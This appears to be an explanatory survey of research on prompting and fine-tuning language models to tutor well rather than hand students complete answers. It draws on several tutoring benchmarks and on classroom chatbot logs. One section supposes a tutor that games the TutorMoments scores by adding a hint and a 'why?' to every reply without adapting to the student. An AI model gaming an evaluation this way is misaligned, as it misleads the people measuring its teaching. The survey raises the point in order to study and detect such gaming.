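# Prompting and Fine-Tuning Language Models to Follow Teaching Norms

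## Teaching norms and the default behaviour of a general-purpose model

Many students now ask large language models for help with homework. These programs write text piece by piece by estimating what should come next. Most are general-purpose, meaning that their developers trained them to assist with any task and gave them no special training for teaching. A school or company that wants such a model to act as a tutor can prompt it, by putting instructions and examples into the text it reads, or fine-tune it, by training it further. How much the model's behaviour has to change depends on how it behaves before anyone asks it to teach.

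Suppose a student asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20. A general-purpose assistant will typically subtract 5 from both sides, divide by 3 and report that x = 5. A tutor would more likely ask what the student would do first to get x on its own, and then wait. The assistant's reply is correct and friendly, but it leaves the student with nothing to do. *TutorMoments* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), similarly notes that a good maths tutor often answers a request for help with a question, while a helpful assistant tends to do the hard part. Letting the student try before explaining is one teaching norm, a standard of good teaching that a tutor should follow.

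### Why the default is a complete answer

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next piece of text well. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so the next stage is instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good replies. Preference training follows, in which people or other models compare replies to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers can vary these later stages one at a time. *TurnWise* (2026), a study of how models handle conversations longer than one exchange, added such conversations to instruction tuning and to preference training separately, using the open model Olmo 3.

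Pretraining already biases the model away from tutoring. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024), Google's report on an early tutoring model, argues that text from the internet contains very little high-quality teaching. It contains plenty of explanations, but a tutor often has to hold explanations back.

Preference training probably matters more. A rater comparing two replies to the equation question sees one that solves the equation and one that asks the student a question. The rater does not see whether the student can solve the next equation alone, so the complete reply has an obvious advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, although they can collect one on every reply.

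*CollabLLM* (2025), a paper on training models to collaborate over several turns, states the problem formally. Ordinary preference training increases R(m_j | t_j), the score of each reply m_j given the preceding conversation t_j, but the user cares about R*(t_1:K | g), the value of the whole K-turn conversation for a goal g. A high sum of single-reply scores does not guarantee a high R*. In the paper's example, a model helping a user write an article drafts a decent introduction and a decent conclusion that do not fit together. The problem looks worse in tutoring, because the goal is for the student to be able to do something afterwards, and that ability is not in the text of the conversation.

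Jurenka and colleagues trace several habits to this focus on the single reply: models ask few follow-up questions, give answers away quickly and produce a "wall of text". They were writing about models from 2023 and early 2024 and warned that some of their observations would soon be out of date, but the training pressure remains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks where it sometimes had to question a simulated user to get missing information. The model then asked needless questions in other conversations too, so its developers added two automatic graders. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. Follow-up questions became rarer. This is a sensible fix for an assistant, since someone who asks for the syntax of a command wants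 the syntax. But a tutor's question such as "What would you do first?" is a follow-up question that also withholds the answer, so both graders could easily penalise it.

### Two levers: the text and the weights

A language model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | x; θ) to each possible reply y, given the text x. This text contains everything the model reads before replying, including any standing instructions, the conversation so far and the student's latest message. Prompting changes only x, while fine-tuning changes θ and so can alter the reply to every x, including those with messages that nobody anticipated.

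Developers and teachers can shape the model's input, x, in two main ways. They can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the student. They can also use few-shot prompting, which places sample exchanges, called in-context examples, in the prompt for the model to imitate. Anyone who can write can use either method and revise the wording within hours.

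Fine-tuning needs data, computing power and access to the weights or to a service that trains them. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example replies and training raises the probability p(y | x; θ) of each one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, using any score the developer can compute. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), for instance, rewards a tutoring model for what a simulated student can do alone after the lesson.

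Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

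Prompting and fine-tuning interact, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model's weights. Jurenka and colleagues found prompted tutoring unreliable, which they attributed to limits on how far a prompt can change the behaviour a model learned in earlier training. They were judging 2024 models, and later ones follow instructions better. Testing their explanation properly means changing either the prompt or the fine-tuning, but not both at once. If a fine-tuned tutor outperforms a prompted one, the difference can be attributed to fine-tuning only if both started from the same underlying model and had equally careful prompts.

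### When to help and when to hold back

Teachers help students all the time, so a good tutor does more than refuse to give answers. This help is usually called scaffolding, meaning temporary support that makes a task manageable for a student. The metaphor goes back to Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), who in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* looked at adults helping small children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The children did most of the building, and the adults helped with the parts the children could not yet manage.

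In *When Help is Unhelpful*, the paper behind Ai2's announcement, Zhang, Ross and colleagues list some typical forms of scaffolding: breaking a problem into parts, offering a simpler version, and demonstrating a correct example. Over-scaffolding means doing thinking the student could have done. Pushing for rigor means asking more of a student who is ready, for example by having them explain a correct answer or setting a harder problem.

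A tutor helping a student solve 3x + 5 = 20 might scaffold by asking which operation would remove the 5. That is useful support for a student who has never seen a two-step equation, but it is over-scaffolding for one who solved four of them yesterday, because choosing the operation was the part worth practising. Once that student has the answer, the tutor could push for rigor by asking whether dividing by 3 first would also have worked, or by moving on to 3x + 5 = x + 21.

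Researchers who built step-by-step tutoring software in the 2000s coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the underlying problem of deciding when a tutor should give help and when it should hold back. Too much help removes the effort that produces learning. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes how withholding help can turn an impasse into productive struggle, but can also frustrate students until they look for a way around the task. Jurenka and colleagues point out that learners feel comfortable demanding a direct answer from an AI system or walking away from it, whereas social norms would keep them working with a human tutor.

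The rubric that Jurenka and colleagues gave their human raters covers both sides of the dilemma. One item is that the tutor does not give away answers too quickly, and another is that it does not ask so many questions that it withholds information unproductively. Neither item defines how soon is too soon or how many questions are too many.

### Fixed rules, conditional norms and skilled judgement

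Teaching norms differ in how much a tutor must know about the student to follow them. Three kinds are worth distinguishing because a prompt may not work equally well for all of them.

Fixed rules apply to every reply, whoever the student is. Examples are "Only ask one question at a time", from a tutor prompt that Jurenka and colleagues quote, and "Keep it direct, concise and friendly", from the system prompt in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms. Anyone can check the first by counting question marks, without knowing anything about the lesson.

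Conditional norms depend on the student's state. For example, a norm might be to explain if the student is stuck and otherwise wait. To follow such a norm, the tutor has to work out whether the condition holds, and the student may not say. *DICE* (2026), which tests how well models choose a tutor's next action, points out that this choice requires modelling where the student stands relative to the current subgoal, not just checking whether a number looks correct. Software can do some of the diagnosis. The system prompt in the UK trial asked the model to address the student's misconception "if they have one", and the learning platform, Eedi, inserted the diagnosed misconception and the student's predicted performance into the prompt before each call to the model. The same instruction is harder to follow for a chatbot that has only the conversation.

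Skilled judgement covers what experienced teachers recognise but seldom put into words. In one transcript that Ai2 shows, a tutor asks what 4/4 means and the student answers "Four fourths". The tutor then states the rule that the same number over itself equals 1, and drills it with 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. It is unclear whether this was the right moment to state the rule, because the student may not have known that four fourths make a whole, or may have known it and misunderstood the question. An experienced teacher would interpret the answer using the preceding half hour of conversation, and might still disagree with a colleague. Zhang and colleagues had maths teachers describe moments like this in free text before sorting them into categories. Jurenka and colleagues concluded from their own attempts that most pedagogy is too nuanced to explain in a prompt.

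A norm can be worded like a fixed rule and still require judgement. One example is "Do not give away solutions prematurely", a principle that Jurenka and colleagues drew from interviews with educators. The word "prematurely" leaves the tutor to decide when to give help and when to withhold it, a problem known as the assistance dilemma.

### What students get when nobody asks the model to teach

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this default behaviour. It analyses StudyChat, a public dataset of conversations from an introductory AI course at a US university in 2024 and 2025. Students could use a chat interface running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for seven programming assignments. The entire system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how much help each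 reply gave on a five-level scale. They included only replies that were followed by another message from the student, which came to 14,637 replies to 203 students.

| Level | What the reply does | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | Gives a complete solution that the student can use directly | 8,085 | 55.2% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 5,899 | 40.3% |
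| Hinting | Points to a relevant concept or to the location of an error | 43 | 0.3% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | 288 | 2.0% |
| Minimal | Gives no substantive help with the task | 322 | 2.2% |

More than 95% of the replies gave an explanation or a solution. The classifier labelled 2% as Prompting, which is the tutor's move in the equation example of asking the student to try first. Even that figure is uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and agreed with each other 95% of the time. The classifier marked three of these replies as Prompting, but the human labels did not match for any of the three.

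The classifier matched the human labels on about three quarters of the replies. Most of its errors came from marking replies as Explaining when the humans considered them Solving, which happened 57 times, while the opposite mistake happened 9 times. Applying those error rates to the full dataset would raise the share of complete solutions from 55% to roughly 65%. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the published figure understates how often the model gave complete solutions.

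These results are only partial evidence of bad teaching. A clear explanation is a good reply to many conceptual questions, and students sent more than 4,500 of those. Lee and colleagues present their numbers as a baseline and make no claim about the ideal level of help. They also found that the average level of help a student had received added almost nothing to predictions of later exam scores, once they accounted for earlier results and the kinds of messages the student sent. But nearly every reply was in the top two levels of help, and with so little variation, this finding is little evidence of whether the help did harm. A separate experiment found that unguided access to AI can lower later results.

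The numbers also come from one course and one fairly old model. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as maths tutors on 205 competition and olympiad problems. Other language models played the students. Half of the student profiles specified a preference for getting a hint and then a chance to attempt the next step, and the other half specified a preference for seeing a demonstration first. The tutors never saw the profiles and had to infer the preference from what the students said. A model judge scored how well each tutor respected the preference on a scale from 0 to 100.

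Models more reliably gave students what they asked for when the students wanted a demonstration (average score 86.6) than when they wanted a hint (75.3). All 20 models showed this gap. It was just as large on problems where every conversation reached a correct solution, so weak mathematics does not explain it. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since the judge has to identify which piece of reasoning the student wanted to keep for themselves, which is harder than checking for a demonstration.

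Still, 75 out of 100 is far from the pattern in StudyChat, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The instructions for the newer models included adapting to any needs the user had stated, and the simulated students stated theirs. A student who asks for a hint has already told the tutor which norm applies. In StudyChat, about a quarter of the replies answered a request to write something, usually code or text for the assignment, and a tutor following teaching norms would have had to withhold what the student wanted.

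## What written instructions change

The students in StudyChat used a model whose only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant, so we cannot compare its replies with those it would have given if asked to teach. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with TutorMoments, a test in which seven language models take over real maths tutoring sessions partway through. Each model took over the same sessions under two different system prompts, with its weights unchanged.

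### How TutorMoments works

The sessions come from an American programme that gives children in grades 2 to 7 one-on-one tutoring online. The tutors are trained volunteers or college students, and the average session lasts 54 minutes and has 384 turns. Twenty-seven experienced maths teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor scaffolded or pushed for rigor, or should have.

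One teacher selected each moment, and several others then independently described what the situation called for, what the tutor did, and how well it worked. In one example, a student starting a new problem said they needed no help, but the tutor walked them through every step with guiding questions. The teacher called this over-scaffolding. It took away the student's chance to make sense of the problem alone and the tutor's chance to find out what the student understood.

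Zhang and colleagues used a language model to convert these descriptions into labels and took the majority view. This gave 738 moments that called for scaffolding and 260 that called for rigor. The test uses all 260 rigor moments and a random 260 of the scaffolding ones. Taking the majority view hides some disagreement among the teachers. When several teachers gave a view on whether a moment suited scaffolding, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigor.

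The teachers also chose a cut point for each moment. The tutoring model reads the session up to that point and then takes over for three turns, with Claude Opus 4.6 replying in between as a simulated student. Claude reads the original transcript, including what happened after the cut, so that it can keep making the mistakes the real child made. The simulated students in pilot runs still learned unrealistically well, so Zhang and colleagues score only the tutor's side of the conversation.

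A model judge, also a version of Claude, does the scoring. It writes a short description of the tutor's three turns in the format the teachers used, splits the description into separate actions, and determines whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded. Leading questions count as scaffolding, and asking why the student took a particular step counts as a push for rigor.

Each tutor gets three scores. Appropriate scaffolding is the share of the 260 scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolds without over-scaffolding. Appropriate rigor is the share of the 260 rigor moments in which the tutor pushes for rigor without over-scaffolding. The third score is the share of all 520 moments in which the tutor avoids over-scaffolding.

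### The plain prompt and the fuller one

The plain prompt places the model in a live session with a school student and contains one instruction about teaching: "Use everything you know about what makes great tutoring". The fuller prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call "evaluation-aware", sets the goal as understanding that the student can apply alone, and it presents every moment as a choice between adding support and asking more of the student. The two mistakes it lists are over-scaffolding, which it describes as the most common failure in tutoring, and missing a chance to push for rigor, for instance by accepting a correct answer straight away. The prompt contains no sample exchanges, so the comparison shows what instructions can do without examples.

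The table gives the results for five of the seven models, in per cent, with the plain prompt first and the fuller prompt second.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 → 86 | 21 → 83 | 46 → 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 → 83 | 8 → 79 | 44 → 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 → 90 | 22 → 71 | 55 → 85 |
| GPT 5.5 | 27 → 77 | 5 → 53 | 17 → 67 |
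| GPT 5.4 mini | 18 → 74 | 2 → 40 | 19 → 60 |
| Human tutors (no prompt) | 46 | 18 | 50 |

Every model improved on every score, and the rigor scores rose most. Of the 260 moments that called for rigor, GPT 5.5 responded suitably in 12 with the plain prompt and 138 with the fuller one. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 54 to 216.

GPT 5.5 may have asked demanding questions in more than the 12 rigor moments it passed, because a push for rigor counts only if the tutor also avoids over-scaffolding. The published scores show roughly how often over-scaffolding ruled out a pass. With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 avoided over-scaffolding in 90 of the 520 moments. At least 70 of those were scaffolding moments, because it passed 70 scaffolding moments and a pass requires no over-scaffolding. That leaves at most 20 rigor moments without over-scaffolding, and it passed 12 of those. In the other 240 or more rigor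 moments, the judge found that GPT 5.5 had helped too much, so a good question in the same three turns would not have counted.

By the same arithmetic, at most 145 rigor moments were free of over-scaffolding under the fuller prompt, and GPT 5.5 passed 138 of them. Most of this model's gain in "rigor" came from over-scaffolding less often.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the tutors' actions into 13 types, which shows what replaced the excess help. With the plain prompt, guiding questions made up 16% to 23% of a model's actions, compared with 10% for the human tutors, and explanations as much as 34%. With the fuller prompt, explanations fell below 15% for most models, while requests for the student to justify an answer rose to between 2.8 and 5.1 times the human rate.

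The models asked students to explain why whenever rigor was needed, although the prompt also mentions harder tasks and transfer to new problems. Human tutors used a wider range of moves, and Ai2 notes that they were much more likely to let the student work independently. The models may have favored "Can you explain why?" because it fits almost any correct answer, while choosing a good harder problem requires a sense of what the student is ready for. The three-turn format may also contribute, since it leaves little room for a student to go away and work.

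### A higher score without more adaptation

The fuller prompt is meant to make the tutor treat different situations differently. A tutor could raise its scores without doing that, because neither main score penalises combining scaffolding with a push for rigor. Zhang and colleagues allow the combination because a tutor may reasonably push, see that the student is struggling and then help. But a tutor that puts a light hint and a "why?" into every exchange can also pass both kinds of moment. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, the public leaderboard for the test, ranks models by the average of the scaffolding and rigor scores, so its rankings would not reveal such a tutor.

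Zhang and colleagues therefore added a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another. Let P(i) be the share of a tutor's actions in rigor moments that belong to type i, and Q(i) the share in scaffolding moments. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln[P(i) / Q(i)],

where the sum runs over all the types of action. If the tutor uses the same mix of actions in both situations, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and D is 0.

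Suppose there are only two types of action, asking for a justification and everything else. A tutor that asks for a justification in 40% of its actions in rigor moments and 20% in scaffolding moments has D = 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8), which is about 0.10. If another tutor asks for a justification in 5% of its actions in both kinds of moment, and a new prompt raises this to 40% in both, its rigor score will probably rise a lot, but D is 0 before and after.

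Claude Opus 4.8 behaved somewhat like this second tutor. Its rigor score quadrupled with the fuller prompt, but its divergence barely changed, from 0.182 to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores rose similarly, and its divergence rose from 0.132 to 0.345, so the fuller prompt made it distinguish more between the two situations. GPT 5.5's divergence rose from 0.050 to 0.128. The human tutors' divergence was 0.177, and Opus 4.8 was already close to that with the plain prompt, which doesn't explain the trade-off.

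A high divergence does not necessarily mean good tutoring. A tutor who pushed struggling students and gave confident ones too much help would also score highly, because the formula measures only the difference between the two mixes. It also does not account for quality within a type, so a well-aimed hint and a useless one both count as hints. The divergence is best used as a check on the main scores. For Opus 4.8, it suggests that the prompt changed the model's general style more than its sensitivity to the student.

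### How much the comparison can support

The fuller prompt includes warnings against giving away answers and against helping before the student has shown a need, and the judge's instructions list nearly the same behaviours as signs of over-scaffolding. This overlap is fair for testing whether a model can follow a stated teaching norm, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the model teaches better in ways the prompt leaves out. The fuller prompt also changes several things at once, including the role ("expert K-12 math tutor"), the goal and the warnings, so nobody can tell which sentences caused the effect.

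The judge is a bigger problem for the rigor scores. Zhang and colleagues checked it against teachers' descriptions of human tutors in sessions set aside for this check. For scaffolding, Opus 4.8 as judge reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it detects), and 1 is perfect. For rigor, F1 was only 0.64, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.55, so the judge missed almost half of the pushes for rigor that teachers had noted.

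These figures do not carry over directly to the replays. If the judge found only 55% of real pushes there too, even a perfect tutor would score about 55%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83%. So the judge must mark pushes more readily in a model's typed replies than in a transcript of human speech. This could be harmless, since a typed "Explain how you got that" is easy to recognise, while a tutor who deliberately stays quiet leaves little trace in a transcript. But the judge may also be giving credit for phrases that only sound rigorous. Teachers would have to label a sample of the replays to distinguish these explanations, because a check on human sessions cannot do so.

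The judge and two of the tutors are Claude models. The paper's text names Opus 4.8 as the judge, while its configuration table lists Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models may prefer their own output. This matters more for the ranking of the tutors than for the effect of the prompt, since the same judge scored both of a model's runs. The scores also show no sign of blanket favouritism, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both Claude tutors on all three measures with the plain prompt. However, Opus 4.8 ran at a higher reasoning setting than the other tutors, which is another reason to treat the ranking with caution.

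The human row in the table is not a fair benchmark for human teaching. Zhang and colleagues asked the teachers to flag moments where tutoring went wrong, so the test over-represents human mistakes, and the models got a fresh attempt at those moments. The human tutors were also speaking, in sessions where turns averaged 9.5 words. Three turns of that length leave far less room to show a strategy than three typed replies. Ai2 warns against concluding from these numbers that AI tutors outperform human teachers.

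I trust the direction of the main result more than its size.

Scoring errors alone probably don't explain the change. They would have to differ enormously between the two prompts to raise GPT 5.5's count of suitable responses from 12 to 138, and the count rose for all seven models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is insufficient for consistently appropriate teaching decisions, but they showed only that one prompt was insufficient for the seven models they tested. They did not try to improve the prompt for each model. They also tested no fine-tuned tutor, so the study gives no reason to think that training would close the remaining gap. The size of that gap is unclear because teachers disagreed about roughly a third of the moments, and even a tutor with excellent judgement would sometimes miss the majority label. Three turns are also too few to show whether a model still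 follows its instructions an hour into a session.

### The same instructions on different models

With the fuller prompt, the seven models' rigor scores still ranged from 40% to 83%. The spread is wider among small models, which schools may prefer because they are cheap and can run on local computers, keeping student data private. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 small models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (weights). The models had to help middle-school students program a simulated underwater robot by dragging blocks together.

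The test has 17 written scenarios, each with a student's question and program. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies from 0 to 2 on each of eight criteria, and a human reviewer checked every score. This check was sensible because when Lane and Kageler tried a small model as the judge, it gave 91% to 96% to a set of replies that a human had scored at 61%.

A prompt asked all 11 models to guide students towards discovering a fix instead of stating it. On the eight debugging questions that tested this, gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, earned 1 point out of 16, or 6%. Ai2's OLMo 3 7B earned the same score, while three other models each earned 13 points, or 81%. gpt-oss 20B was otherwise reasonably capable, scoring 74% for making clear what the student should do next. Lane and Kageler call its behaviour a "helpfulness compulsion" and suspect that preference training reinforced it.

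The same prompt limited replies to between one and three sentences. This rule is easy for a person to check, but small models did not always follow it. Conciseness scores, which were based on a character count, ranged from 0% to 100%. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 81% on giving hints and 9% on keeping them short.

Lane and Kageler also compared two versions of the prompt, one with about 50 words of teaching instructions and one with about 400, including advice to acknowledge what already works and notes on common bugs. The longer version raised the overall scores of 10 models by an average of 11 percentage points and lowered the remaining model's score by 1.5 points. But Lane and Kageler wrote the longer version after seeing the models fail on these 17 questions, then tested it on the same questions with one reply to each, so some of the gain may disappear on new questions.

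Even if the whole gain is real, it is small beside the 40-point difference between the best model (89%) and the worst (49%) on the same longer prompt. Model size does not explain that difference well. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scored 79%, ahead of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model at 73%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model scored 52%, while a general-purpose Qwen model of similar size scored 78%. This pattern fits the idea that later training determines how well a teaching prompt works, although 11 models are too few to separate the effect of training from that of their other differences. Lane and Kageler leave the comparison between fine-tuned models and the best prompted ones to future work.

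Researchers wrote all of these prompts knowing how they would score the replies, an advantage classroom teachers do not have. In *Will It Teach as Intended*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle-school teachers about an hour to build chatbots by filling in fields such as "Purpose" and "Rules". Most wrote teaching strategies into the rules, and 14 added limits such as not giving direct answers. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol compare what each teacher had written with the chatbot's replies to the teacher's test messages.

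Of the 27 chatbots, 24 met the criterion for responding to the message, 22 for keeping to the character and tone the teacher had chosen, 19 for following the rules, and 16 for serving the stated purpose. The figure for purpose may be too low, because a purpose such as planning an experiment describes a whole activity, which a single reply can rarely fulfil. The figure for rules may be too high, because a chatbot could pass by following most of the rules while breaking the most important one.

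The teachers could switch between six models, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One teacher gave two models the instruction not to give the answer, and only one followed it. Riahi and colleagues do not report pass rates by model, so it is unclear how many failures came from weak models and how many from vague instructions.

Prompt changes can also appear to make no difference. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (Barlog, Craig and Peng, 2026) compared standard prompts with deliberately defective ones in 240 evaluations of four tutors (ChatGPT, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3). The overall score for how well replies suited the learner changed by only 0.002 on average. But that score combines six others, some of which traded off against each other, so it can stay the same while the teaching changes. The result therefore does not contradict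 TutorMoments, which scores particular behaviours separately.

### Why some ratings put models close to experts

Lightly prompted models did better in other research. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, analysed replies to student mistakes in 296 maths dialogues. Expert tutors and seven models replied to all of them, and novice tutors to 76. The seven were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and the example prompt only gave the model the role of an experienced teacher responding "in a useful and caring way". In human annotators' ratings, experts scored well above novices, and the larger models came close to the experts.

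The ratings covered whether the reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance, and made clear what to do next. They did not measure whether the tutor helped too much. Every dialogue also contained a student error, so the dataset has no moments like those in TutorMoments where a student is succeeding and needs a harder question. A model can respond to mistakes nearly as well as an expert and still over-help students who haven't made one.

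The study also contains signs of the same weakness. Models generally pressed students for reasoning and accuracy less than the experts did, even though replies that pressed for these tended to get higher ratings. An automatic classifier measured these moves, and it was fairly weak at detecting when a reply pressed for accuracy, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The comparison is also limited because the prompt allowed the models only one sentence, which rules out most of what a tutor does over several turns. At least one model technically met this limit with a sentence of nearly 100 words that first suggested the student had made a mistake and then confirmed that the calculation was correct.

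More recently, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaches maths quickly and mostly correctly, but that individual lessons with a human tutor work better. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the study highlighted one AI tool's difficulty giving students high-quality feedback, a skill close to the one Abdulsalam and Aroyehun had found to be nearly at expert level.

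### Results on newer models

General progress in models since Zhang and colleagues ran their test seems to have helped somewhat. TutorBench, a benchmark from Scale Labs, grades responses with checklists that expert tutors wrote for each example, and it penalizes critical failures heavily. One of its tasks is to give a useful hint without revealing the final answer. *OmniEdu* (2026), a report on open models for education, lists scores of 46% for GPT-5.4, 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5. These gains are modest and leave a lot of room for improvement.

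Differences between developers also persist. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash tutor students for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. They kept the prompts sparse to measure the models rather than their own prompting skill. They checked the transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as letting the student attempt a problem before showing a solution.

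Models from the same company behaved alike, and the companies' ranges did not overlap. Anthropic's models showed the behaviours most often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that training practices shared across a company's models may be responsible. Their measure is crude because a behaviour counts if it appears once in an hour-long session, which favours talkative tutors. They also kept the prompts fixed, so they could not measure how much a detailed prompt would have reduced the differences.

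Even the newest models that Deng and colleagues tested still did better when someone wanted a demonstration than when someone wanted a hint.

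## What example dialogues in the prompt add

The fuller TutorMoments prompt described good tutoring but included no example dialogues. A developer who wants a model to give hints can also include a few exchanges in which a tutor gives one. These in-context examples can convey what a rule leaves out, such as how long a reply should be and how much help a first hint should contain.

### How a model uses examples

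If a prompt contains four student questions, each followed by a short reply that ends in a question, the model is likely to generate the same kind of reply to a fifth question. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect its replies only while they are in the prompt.

Adding examples to a prompt can greatly improve a model's accuracy on a simple word task. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of whether a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, responds to a word with its opposite. Accuracy was 0% with no examples, presumably because nothing in the prompt indicated the task. It rose to 31% with one example, 83% with four and 95% with 32. The model could probably produce most of these opposites already, and the examples showed which task to do. A general-purpose model can likewise write both a hint and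 a full solution, so a few examples might be enough to make it favor the hint.

A model may learn something different from an example than the developer intended. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) altered the examples in a prompt to see which parts mattered. They used pretrained models without instruction tuning and had GPT-4 score the replies out of 10. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with three question-and-answer pairs. With only the three answers, it still scored 6.83. Using answers from unrelated kinds of question, which had the wrong style as well as the wrong content, reduced the score to 3.73.

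The model seems to have learned mostly what an answer looks like. That would be a problem in tutoring, because a teaching norm ties the reply to the student's situation, and a hint that is right after one message can be wrong after another. With six examples, full pairs outscored answers alone by a wider margin (7.81 against 6.98), which suggests the model made some use of the pairing. However, Zhao and colleagues had chosen the three extra examples because they raised the score when given as pairs.

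### One norm as a rule and as two exchanges

Take the norm of letting a student try first. As a rule, it could be: "Let the student try before you explain."

A developer could instead show the teaching norm with two example exchanges. In the first, a student writes, "Can you solve 3x + 5 = 20 for me?" and the tutor replies, "Let's see how far you get. What would you do first?" In the second, a student writes, "I took away 5 and got 3x = 15, but now I'm stuck," and the tutor replies, "Good, that step works. What would undo multiplying by 3?"

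| Decision | The rule | The two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects it covers | All of them | Equations, and perhaps others |
| Length of a reply | Open | Two short sentences |
| Tone | Open | Informal, with praise for a specific step |
| What to do after a partial attempt | Explaining is allowed | Ask a narrower question |
| What to do after several failed attempts | Explaining is allowed | Open |
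| What to do when a student asks what "coefficient" means | Make the student guess, if read literally | Open, but the pattern suggests another question |

The exchanges give more detail about style and the second step, while the rule covers more situations. Neither gives good guidance on answering a student who wants a definition. The exchanges also share features unrelated to the norm: both concern the same equation, and both replies end in a question. Two examples aren't enough for a model to infer whether a reply must always end that way. A third exchange in which the tutor simply explains a term would help.

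It is hard to control a model's timing with a written instruction. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the UK classroom trial, the prompt asked LearnLM, a model Google had fine-tuned for teaching, to take a Socratic approach and guide students towards finding their own mistakes. Human tutors checked every message before students saw it and changed about a quarter of them. Even with this prompt and training, 44% of those changes adjusted the pacing, often because the model kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Another 20% adjusted the tone or persona.

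Examples seem to affect the length of replies. In *EvalConvoLearn*, Moreau-Pernet (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 tutor simulated students with and without three sample replies from a real tutor. The samples shortened the average reply from 51 words to 46. The simulated students also solved fewer problems within seven turns, perhaps because the shorter replies gave away less. This is a small change. The experiment was designed to make the simulation more realistic, so it doesn't show whether the tutoring improved.

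### What the CS50 logs show

The best-known test of examples in a working tutor comes from CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, which many people also take online. Its staff built a chatbot called the CS50 Duck, whose purpose they describe as "leading students toward answers rather than spoiling them outright". *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 211,000 students had used the duck by mid-November 2024, at an average cost of $1.50 per student per year.

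The duck ran on OpenAI's models with a system prompt of close to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that instructed the model not to give direct code solutions. Liu and colleagues searched about 10 million messages for code blocks, the formatted sections in which chatbots display code. About 2.1 million replies (22%) and about 635,000 of the 1.3 million conversations (48%) contained one.

The search for code blocks also counts two-line reminders of how a loop works and lines quoted from the student's own code, and it misses complete solutions described in ordinary sentences. Liu and colleagues found that the duck often gave a full answer after a phrase like "here's a basic example", and that its "hints" often listed detailed next steps, but they don't report how often either happened. The true rate of answer leakage, in which the tutor reveals what the student was meant to find, could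 be well below 22%, or conceivably above it.

The code blocks were also concentrated in some conversations. Conversations with any code averaged more than three replies containing it (2.1 million replies across 635,000 conversations). Some students probably kept asking for code. The model's earlier replies may also have contributed, because they remain in its input. A code block in the second reply could then act as an in-context example for the third.

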